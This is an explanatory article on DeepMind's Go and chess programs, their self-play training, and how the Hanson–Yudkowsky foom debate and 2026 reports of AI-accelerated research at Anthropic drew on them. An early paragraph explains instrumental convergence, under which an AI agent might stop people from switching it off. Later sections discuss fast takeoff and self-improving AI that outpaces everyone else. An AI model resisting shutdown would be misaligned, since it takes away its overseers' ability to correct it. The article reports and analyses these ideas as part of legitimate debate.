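# How AlphaGo and AlphaZero were cited on both sides of AI risk debates

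## What the game-playing programs did and what kind of task they faced

Between 2016 and 2018, DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent firm, introduced three programs that play board games better than any person. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, became stronger than AlphaGo without studying any human games. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind first described it in December 2017 and published a fuller account in the journal *Science* a year later.

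People on opposing sides of the debate about AI risk soon cited the same results from these programs as evidence. Part of that debate concerns takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human-level to far superhuman general ability. A fast takeoff would last days, weeks or months, and some writers saw a small preview of one in AlphaGo Zero, which went from random moves to superhuman Go in three days. Others noted that the programs could do little else, and asked whether a very capable AI has to be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on its environment. Agents cause particular concern because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, are useful for many different goals. If the thesis holds, an agent with an innocent goal could still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

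How well either reading fits the programs depends on how they learned, and on what kind of problem a board game is.

### Go and the first AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but the number of possible games makes Go hard for a computer. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences of moves in Go and 10<sup>123</sup> in chess, so no program can check them all in either game.

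Chess programmers had long worked around this by writing programs that look some moves ahead, stop, and score the resulting position using a hand-written formula based on pieces, pawn structure, king safety and so on. The same approach worked poorly for Go because nobody found rules of thumb that judged a Go position well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning in games. Before AlphaGo, observers expected it would take at least another decade for a computer to beat a professional.

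DeepMind trained neural networks to do the judging instead. A policy network assigned a probability to each legal move, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. Training had three stages. The team first taught the policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions held back for testing, it picked the expert's move 57% of the time. The second stage was self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing against itself. The policy network played earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins, until it beat the version trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games. In the third stage, the team trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game. They had first tried training it on complete human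 games, but it memorised the results and judged new positions poorly.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The search simulates many continuations and runs more of them for moves that look promising. AlphaGo evaluated the positions it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", in which a fast, crude policy played the game out to the end.

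In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Five months later, an improved version, which DeepMind's papers call AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he had expected to win easily.

### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero's training

AlphaGo Zero dropped much of this apparatus. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program with a single neural network that uses no rollouts and no human games. In training, the program repeatedly plays games with the help of search, then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search recommended and the winner.

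The network takes in a board position $s$ and puts out two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives each possible move a probability, and $v$ is a number between −1 and +1, where +1 means the player whose turn it is is certain to win. Training starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

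Before each move of a self-play game the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. A simulation walks down the tree of moves examined so far until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain. For each move $a$ in each position $s$, the tree stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions that simulations reached through that move, and a prior probability $P(s,a)$, which comes from the network. At every step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest sum of average value and a bonus $U$:

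$$a = \arg\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + U(s,a)\big), \qquad U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The bonus is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, because $N(s,a)$ is in the denominator, so in the long run the choice of move depends mainly on the average value. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls how much the search explores.

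For example, suppose 16 simulations have passed through a position with three candidate moves, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the formula gives the following scores.

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Average value *Q* | Bonus *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
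| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.45 |

The next simulation goes to C, although C has the lowest prior and the lowest average value, because a single visit gives little evidence about how good C is. The simulation follows C to a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the program passes the value back up the path. If the value is −0.35 for the player choosing between A, B and C, then C has two visits and an average of (0.05 − 0.35) / 2 = −0.15. Its total drops to about 0.12, and the following simulation returns to A. If the value had been +0.55, C's average would have risen to 0.30 and the search would have gone down C again.

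When the simulations are finished, the program converts visit counts into probabilities for actual play:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

For the first 30 moves, the "temperature" $\tau$ is 1, so each move's probability equals its share of the visits. After that, $\tau$ is close to zero, so the program plays the most visited move. If moves A, B and C receive 1,200, 320 and 80 visits in an early-game search, their probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5%, compared with 50%, 30% and 20% from the network alone.

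The same network plays both sides until the game is over. The rules then determine the winner, and the program goes back over the game and labels each position with the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position now comes with two targets. The search probabilities $\pi$ are the target for the network's move probabilities, and the result $z$ is the target for its value. Training changes the weights so as to reduce this loss:

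$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted value was from the result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which guards against overfitting. If the network in the example had valued the position at 0.15 and the player to move went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72. The second would be 0.84, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network learned to produce probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% by itself.

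The network improves because search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network learns to produce those moves without searching. The updated network then guides the next round of searches, which finds better moves again. This loop resembles capability amplification, an earlier proposal from AI safety research to make a weak system stronger by letting it use many of its own outputs together, then train it to imitate the stronger result.

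A loop of this kind could in principle reinforce its own errors, since a random network guides the first searches. The rules of the game prevent this because they determine the winner regardless of the network's estimates. When a simulation happens to reach a finished position, the program scores that position by the rules as well. Correct information about who wins therefore enters at the final moves, and over many cycles it spreads through the value estimates to earlier positions, back towards the opening.

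Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the top of each search so that the program might try any move. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating new games.

### What the programs achieved

In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours the team played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time for each side, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0.

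During this run, the program learned Go in partly the same order as humans do. At three hours it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it handled territory and the survival of groups of stones. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. But it was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

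For a second run, the team trained a network about twice as deep for 40 days, over 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60–0 against top professionals in online games in January 2017, by 89 games to 11. The paper reports no match between AlphaGo Zero and a person, but its margins of victory over programs that had beaten the best humans make its superhuman strength hard to doubt.

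The same paper measures how much of the strength came from search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full program from the 40-day run rated 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. Without search, the trained network played its most probable move and rated 3,055, slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui and more than 2,000 points below the same network with search.

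AlphaZero was both a simplification of AlphaGo Zero and an advance on it. It dropped the 400-game trials and updated one network continuously. It predicted the expected outcome instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. It did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which AlphaGo Zero had used to turn each training position into eight. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo in under two. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

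In the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested the program under harder conditions. They gave each side three hours per game instead of one minute per move, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Repeated training runs ended at similar strength, so the rapid improvement was not a fluke.

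Both papers give the same four-hour figure for chess, but their figures for Go differ. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours and finished training in 34 hours. In the *Science* paper, it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours and finished training in 13 days. The preprint's headline claim of superhuman play in all three games within 24 hours does not appear in the *Science* abstract. Anyone who quotes these times as evidence about the speed of AI should name the paper and say how much hardware was used.

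DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The learning procedure carried over from Go to chess almost unchanged, but the trained chess network could not play Go, and the copies did not share what they learned. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, but each trained program could play only one game.

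### What each program was given

The versions differ most in how much human knowledge went into them.

| Program | Human games | Hand-made inputs about Go | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Yes, 30 million positions in the version that played Fan Hui | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes, to start its training | Yes | 60–0 against top professionals online |
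| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | None | None beyond the rules and the symmetries of the board | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee; 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | None | None beyond the rules | Passed Stockfish at chess after about four hours |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and rollouts. Its defeat by AlphaGo Zero therefore suggests that human knowledge had become unnecessary, and perhaps a burden, although one match cannot separate the effects of the human games from those of the other differences. A second experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper better isolates the effect of the human games. Silver and colleagues trained a network of identical design only to predict expert moves. It chose the professional's move in 54% of test positions, compared with 49%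 for the self-taught network from the three-day run, but it was the weaker player, and the self-taught program surpassed its playing strength within the first day.

"Nothing but the rules" is a fair summary of what AlphaGo Zero received if the rules include a perfect simulator of Go, which supplied the legal moves in any position, the position after any move, and the winner of any finished game. Its network took its input as a 19-by-19 image, a format that suits a Go board. Human researchers had borrowed the network's design from image recognition and used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings. Silver and colleagues list most of this as items that somebody would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, did not use the symmetries of the board, but it still had a perfect simulator.

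### Closed and open tasks

Silver and colleagues describe their approach as "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". They add that methods that first succeeded in such games have since worked in robotics, industrial control and online recommendation. Later arguments about the programs largely concern how far methods like these can transfer beyond games, and therefore which features of Go the training cycle relies on.

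The program can search 1,600 continuations per move only because it can simulate the game exactly, computing what follows from each move without playing it on a real board. If the simulator were slightly inaccurate, the search would find moves that win in the simulator but lose in the real game.

The training target $z$ requires a score that a computer can calculate from the board. The scoring rules that people use are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries between their territories, as happens in games between beginners or random programs. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with the stricter Tromp–Taylor rules and kept the Chinese rules for matches. The target also records only who won, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by a large margin.

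Go is also a game of complete information. Both players see the whole board. The network's input consists of the stones in the eight most recent positions and the colour to play, which is practically everything that bears on the next move. The game has a definite end, when both sides pass, and training games stopped after at most 722 moves, so each position could be labelled soon after it was played.

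Finally, once AlphaGo Zero's training had begun, nobody judged its moves, labelled positions or served as an opponent. It played 4.9 million games in three days, too fast for people to have done any of this. Even when the earlier version played a person, as it did against Lee Sedol, its input described the stones and not the player. The first AlphaGo had one component that could be considered a model of people, the policy network that predicted what an expert would play, but AlphaGo Zero had no such component.

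These features distinguish closed tasks from open ones. A closed task has exact rules that a computer can simulate, a score that can be determined from the finished work alone, and a definite end. Playing Go is a closed task, and so is writing a formal proof, because a program can check each line without consulting a mathematician. The success of an open task depends on what happens in the world, including what people do. Negotiating a treaty is an open task because no simulator reliably predicts how the other governments will respond, the parties may dispute for decades whether the treaty worked, and the people on the other side adapt to whatever the negotiator tries.

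A closed task can be very hard, as Go is, and an open task can be as easy as buying a train ticket. A closed task can also involve hidden information. Poker players hide their cards, but a computer can still deal the hands, apply the rules and count the chips. Silver and colleagues name poker among the games in which self-play had already reached a high level.

Many valuable tasks lie somewhere between the two. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of that program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped to apply similar techniques to other "structured problems", such as protein folding, energy consumption and the search for new materials. A protein's shape is a definite fact, but establishing it takes a laboratory measurement, whereas the winner of a Go game can be worked out from the stones on the board. Cutting a building's energy use also depends on the weather, the machinery and the people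 inside. Looking back after ten years, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. AlphaProof proves formal mathematical statements, a fully closed task because a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, just as the rules of Go determine who has won.

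## The argument from AlphaGo Zero to fast takeoff

In October 2017, the month DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the program was evidence for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s. He was addressing Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had disagreed with him about takeoff since 2008.

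### A few insights or many details

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky shared a blog in 2008 and argued there about what would happen once AI came close to human ability. MIRI later published the posts and the transcript of a 2011 live debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within the century and that an economy containing it would grow far faster than today's. Yudkowsky expected the growth to come from a single AI that became good enough at designing AI to improve itself. Each improvement would help it find the next, and within weeks or even hours it would be far smarter than anything else around. They called this "foom". Hanson did not rule it out, but thought that people greatly overestimated its probability. He expected improvements to spread among many firms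 and systems, so that the whole economy would speed up.

This reflected a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson about what makes a system capable. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how to build a mind mattered most, and in 2011 he estimated that about ten were still missing. Hanson thought that large insights were rare, and that most of a system's ability comes from a large collection of facts, skills and special-purpose parts that many people build up over time.

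Hanson made the point with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers would be unusually useful for building better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a useful tool also requires "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

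Yudkowsky's main evidence was the gap between people and chimpanzees. He argued that a better brain architecture had let humans outcompete species with millions of years' head start. Hanson replied that the important change was the ability to accumulate culture, which humans could gain only once. He said that even people with somewhat better brains would lose to the rest of humanity if they lived alone in a forest without that accumulated culture.

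A team that keeps to itself falls behind if capability takes thousands of parts from many teams, but if it takes only a few insights, the team that finds the last one may need nobody else. Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull away, such as quality that depends on a few crucial design choices, and conditions that hold it back, such as leaked information and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own next round of work.

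Their predictions are scattered over some 700 pages. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review from 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn extracted the ones that later events could test. The main ones are these:

| Question | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected |
|---|---|---|
| Can an AI do without what people have learned? | Largely, given the right architecture | No, accumulated knowledge is most of what matters |
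| How much computing power does a human-level mind need? | A desktop computer from 2008 might be enough | A lot, since old methods succeed once hardware is cheap enough |
| Can separate AI systems share knowledge and improvements? | Only with great difficulty | Increasingly, as designs converge on common standards |
| Who leads when AI nears human level? | One project, possibly a small one | Many firms, none far ahead |

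### Yudkowsky's claim after the Lee Sedol match

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) first counted the Go programs as evidence for his side. He wrote the post after the second game against Lee Sedol and published it while AlphaGo was winning the third. He thought everything about AlphaGo matched the local picture, since one company had a large insight and jumped ahead of everyone else, even though it had published its method for the October 2015 version. As far as he knew, the company had not worked with the firms that sold Go programs and had used few of the refinements in the best open-source ones.

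The core technology resembled that of an earlier DeepMind program, which learned dozens of Atari video games from screen pixels without being adjusted for each game. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view implied that different companies should have specialised in different games and traded components. In 2008 Yudkowsky had pointed out that AI companies did not trade components, and Hanson had answered that they would once the technology improved. By 2016 the technology had improved, but AI companies were still not trading components.

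Professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee was doing well until late in the game. In the post, Yudkowsky inferred from this that people could no longer see a superhuman player's mistakes, and he compared looking for them to searching share prices by eye for exploitable patterns. He also argued that an AI spends very little time near human level as it improves, joking that AlphaGo had been about as good as the best players for "a week in late January".

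Lee then won the fourth game, in which some of AlphaGo's moves were simply bad. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated his post. He now described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs", and thought people might be able to understand and exploit a stronger program's flaws for longer than he had assumed. This undercuts what he wrote about undetectable mistakes, and some of what he wrote about how briefly programs stay near human level. It doesn't affect his claim about DeepMind's lead, because that claim compares AlphaGo with other programs, not with Lee.

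Hanson replied that year that a small, secretive team often gives a firm a lead in one product, and that a single innovation can make a large difference to that product. But a nation combines the work of so many teams that no single innovation matters much, and it would harm itself by refusing to exchange ideas with others. He argued that an AI with near-human competence at almost all the mental work in an economy would be as broad as a nation, while a Go program is about as broad as an ordinary software product. He therefore saw nothing unusual in AlphaGo's sudden rise. He said he would change his mind if a dataset of software projects showed that some class of AI programs combined unusually large jumps with unusually wide use.

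A commenter raised another objection in *AlphaGo*, a forum thread about the victory over Fan Hui. In January 2016 Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was a sign that little time might remain before general AI. The commenter answered that this argument "proves too much", because when programs beat professionals at draughts and chess, people could just as well have said that search through many possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson recalls that people in the 1960s did expect a machine that could solve chess to be able to do anything.

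The chess comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers general ability from skill at a hard game, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's case against Hanson. Chess programs like Deep Blue used hand-written formulas, the sort of accumulated detail that Hanson emphasised, whereas AlphaGo, and later AlphaZero in chess itself, learned to evaluate positions.

### The argument of October 2017

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case, because it had learned from no human games at all. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, relies on four premises about the program:

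1. It discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and played better than the versions that had used it.
2. Its design was simpler than that of the first AlphaGo.
3. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else.
4. The gain was very fast, although the program did not redesign itself.

None of these is about general AI, so the argument needs a further step. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that it lacks some ability people have, which he called the human special sauce. But Hanson expected even AI with that ability to improve slowly, one field at a time, with components from a large market. Yudkowsky reasoned that if Hanson were right, AI without the ability should not look like AlphaGo Zero. He called the program "an element of evidence" for his position.

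He also conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn it. Hanson could still argue that the wider world contains many hard-to-learn facts that human culture has collected over centuries and that an AI could not absorb quickly. Yudkowsky wanted this recorded as a new assumption on which the world's survival would depend, so that people could watch for evidence against it.

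Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero added one more simple general tool to an already large stock. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted statistical trends far better than people, using simple methods that work in many fields. All these tools together had not come close to human-level general AI. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Finding another tool is therefore weak evidence that simple tools will ever be enough for general AI. The team that found the last tool needed could outgrow the rest of the world only if simple tools were enough.

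With this reply, Hanson rejects the inference from narrow to general AI. Yudkowsky assumed that generality would make progress easier, so if a narrow system could improve quickly, a general one would improve even faster. Hanson thought generality was the source of the difficulty, because a system that does everything an economy does needs all the detail that a Go program can ignore. AlphaGo Zero's results could not show who was right, because the program played only Go.

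In the discussion that followed, several people objected that Hanson was treating weak evidence as no evidence. He compared AlphaGo Zero to a large terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. But every day without an attack is slight evidence of the opposite, and the whole record may show no change. Suppose that a major new tool appears in one year out of five if Yudkowsky is right, and in one year out of ten if Hanson is. A year with such a tool doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, because 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Each year without one multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, so six such years almost exactly cancel the doubling. A commenter replied that there had been no such quiet period, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned Atari games. AlphaGo Zero was therefore more like a third or fourth data point than a first.

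Yudkowsky later complained in an interview that Hanson left open "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". Hanson quotes the remark in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* and answers that two big jumps in a row would shift his view, as would data showing that machine learning citations are unusually concentrated in a few papers. In the 2019 interview he says that citations are about equally concentrated in every academic field. Citation data does test his view, but only indirectly, because a citation shows that researchers mentioned a paper, not how much its idea improved a system.

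### Human knowledge, discarded and then absorbed

Yudkowsky's premise about human knowledge is true of Go, since the self-taught program beat its predecessors. Whether it holds elsewhere depends on the kind of knowledge required. One commenter on his 2017 post pointed out that everything relevant to a Go game is on the board, while most of what any person knows comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China can learn facts about it only from what others say or write, and a general AI would be in the same position.

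Peter McCluskey, another commenter, had moved towards Hanson's view of humans and chimpanzees after reading Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of an intelligence test battery, and better only at learning from others. If people owe their success mainly to social learning, Yudkowsky's comparison with apes is evidence for the importance of inherited knowledge, not against it.

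The most general AI systems since then have relied heavily on human knowledge. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture. 1a3orn counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky and GPT-4 as some evidence for Hanson, and thinks the balance depends on which kind of system matters more for general intelligence. By late 2026 that question is settled, because the systems with the broadest abilities descend from GPT-4 and its competitors. They also train by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but they start from human text.

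Hanson was right that the knowledge mattered but badly wrong about how machines would get it. He had praised Cyc, a project in which engineers enter facts about the world by hand as logical statements, and predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance, and he was right. Language models learned directly from ordinary writing, in training runs far shorter than a human education. Part of the assumption that Yudkowsky wanted written down in 2017, that AI could not absorb human culture quickly, has proved false.

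### Simple designs that generalise

AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of AlphaGo's two, and it needed no rollouts. One commenter thought Hanson had missed the significance of this. Earlier game programs had used a complicated combination of parts to capture a game's structure, the commenter argued, and a single tool had now replaced them and played better. A second commenter thought the lesson depended on whether "the AI system" meant the trained network, which could play only one game, or the training apparatus, which could be applied to many. The second commenter did not see how the result could favour Hanson at all, but thought it debatable how much it favoured Yudkowsky.

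A third commenter found Hanson somewhat more convincing, but said that a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform in design would change that, as would a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero could be only one instance in such a record.

Language models soon began to supply that record. A few years later, Daniel Kokotajlo reread the 2017 post and noted that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Both models used a standard design, the transformer, and needed no extra training for individual tasks. GPT-3 was substantially better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. This is strong evidence against the view, which Hanson still held in 2019, that the key to intelligence is a large collection of tools, each less than fully general.

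In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that, on the line between his position and Hanson's, events had landed beyond his own, on "the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He said that systems like GPT-3 had simpler designs and generalised more widely than he had argued was possible. 1a3orn searched the book for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise well and did not find one. Yudkowsky had said that human-level AI would be broad and that only a few insights were missing, but neither statement implies that prediction. A machine based on a few principles can still have a complicated design, as a rocket does.

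Others replied that deep learning did not lie on that line and had contradicted both men. Hanson was wrong about the number of specialised parts, and Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power, which he thought mattered much less than ideas. 1a3orn dates the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on graphics processors so that it could be much larger than earlier networks. For most of the following decade, the computing power used in leading training runs doubled about every six months. This would have greatly surprised anyone who had believed that a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind. Some commenters on the review defend Yudkowsky by arguing that, with today's algorithms, researchers in 2008 could have made rapid progress even on the hardware of the time. Nobody can test this, but what happened fits Hanson's expectation that old methods would succeed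 as hardware became cheaper.

1a3orn concludes that Hanson predicted slightly better than Yudkowsky overall, but that depends on how much weight each prediction gets. AlphaGo Zero most directly illustrates that one simple learning method can replace a great deal of specialised engineering, and on that point Yudkowsky's view has held up much better than Hanson's.

### The lead of one laboratory

Yudkowsky gave two possible reasons why nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero: either that Google had its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, which were not generally available, or that DeepMind was unusually skilled at using published ideas. Only the second helps his case much, because he had in mind a small team with an insight, and a lead from better chips depends instead on a large company's resources and a long industrial supply chain.

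Later leads in general AI have been real but temporary. Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 led by one or two years before others clearly surpassed it. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied on its index of general capability. Both companies are very large, unlike the small group working in a basement discussed in the 2011 debate.

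One reason for the closeness is that improvements to one system can be used in others. 1a3orn points out that AI research has converged on neural networks, and largely on transformers, so a better transformer would help with speech, images and text. Hanson had predicted this kind of convergence, while Yudkowsky expected most improvements to stay inside the system that made them. Sharing what a trained model has learned is harder. Researchers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, but commenters on the review object that this usually requires networks with a common starting point, and that companies mostly train new models without reusing old ones.

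An AI company could be further ahead than any public comparison shows. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that AI companies have stronger internal models than the ones they sell.

Hanson restated his case in 2023, in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He argued that foom needs three things together, each of them rare: a very large jump, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two are probably correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would bring both. If half of all very large jumps were also broad, the chance of all three would rise to one in 200.

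### Speed, and AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's remaining premise is that computer Go took only about two years to go from programs that could not challenge a professional to programs that no professional could hope to beat. In 2008 he had based most of his case for foom on self-improvement. He now wrote that better and simpler designs seemed able to produce something similar without it. He admitted that he had not foreseen this and would have lost money betting against it.

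How fast the gain was depends on whether one counts days, games, computing power or years of research, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's reading on such grounds. Hanson conceded in 2019 that AlphaGo was a jump, but considered it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Yudkowsky himself later inferred that if AI can pass human level simply by growing, as the argument assumes, it might stay somewhat above that level for a while before any self-improving burst begins, which is awkward for foom.

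By 2026 AI was contributing enough to AI research for outsiders to try to measure the effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the benchmark figure behind this estimate, which is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

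METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. At twice the old speed, a year brings an extra year's worth of progress, and about 0.8 of that extra year would be due to AI.

Engelbart's team never achieved this kind of substantial speedup from using tools to make better tools. The speedup fits badly with Hanson's 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away. But it is still far from foom as Yudkowsky defined it, since doing two years' work in one is much slower than passing everyone else within weeks. A single doubling would also make progress faster but steady, whereas foom requires each improvement to shorten the wait for the next.

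The main uncertainty is whether that will happen. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI research without human help less than a year away. He adds that the result surprised many specialists, including METR's own team, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

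The estimate may also be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which makes them more like Go than most work is, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does, however, find a general acceleration on three of four measures. It connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' estimates, which suggested that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

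Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". His explanation implies that the methods would work at other companies, as Hanson expected in the old dispute, so the size of Anthropic's advantage depends on how long it can keep them secret. METR did not examine any other laboratory and could not say whether competitors are speeding up as much.

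People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but remains much worse at judging which goals to pursue. AlphaGo Zero's training required no such judgment, because the rules of Go fixed the goal in advance.

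## How fast the gains were in games, computing power and years

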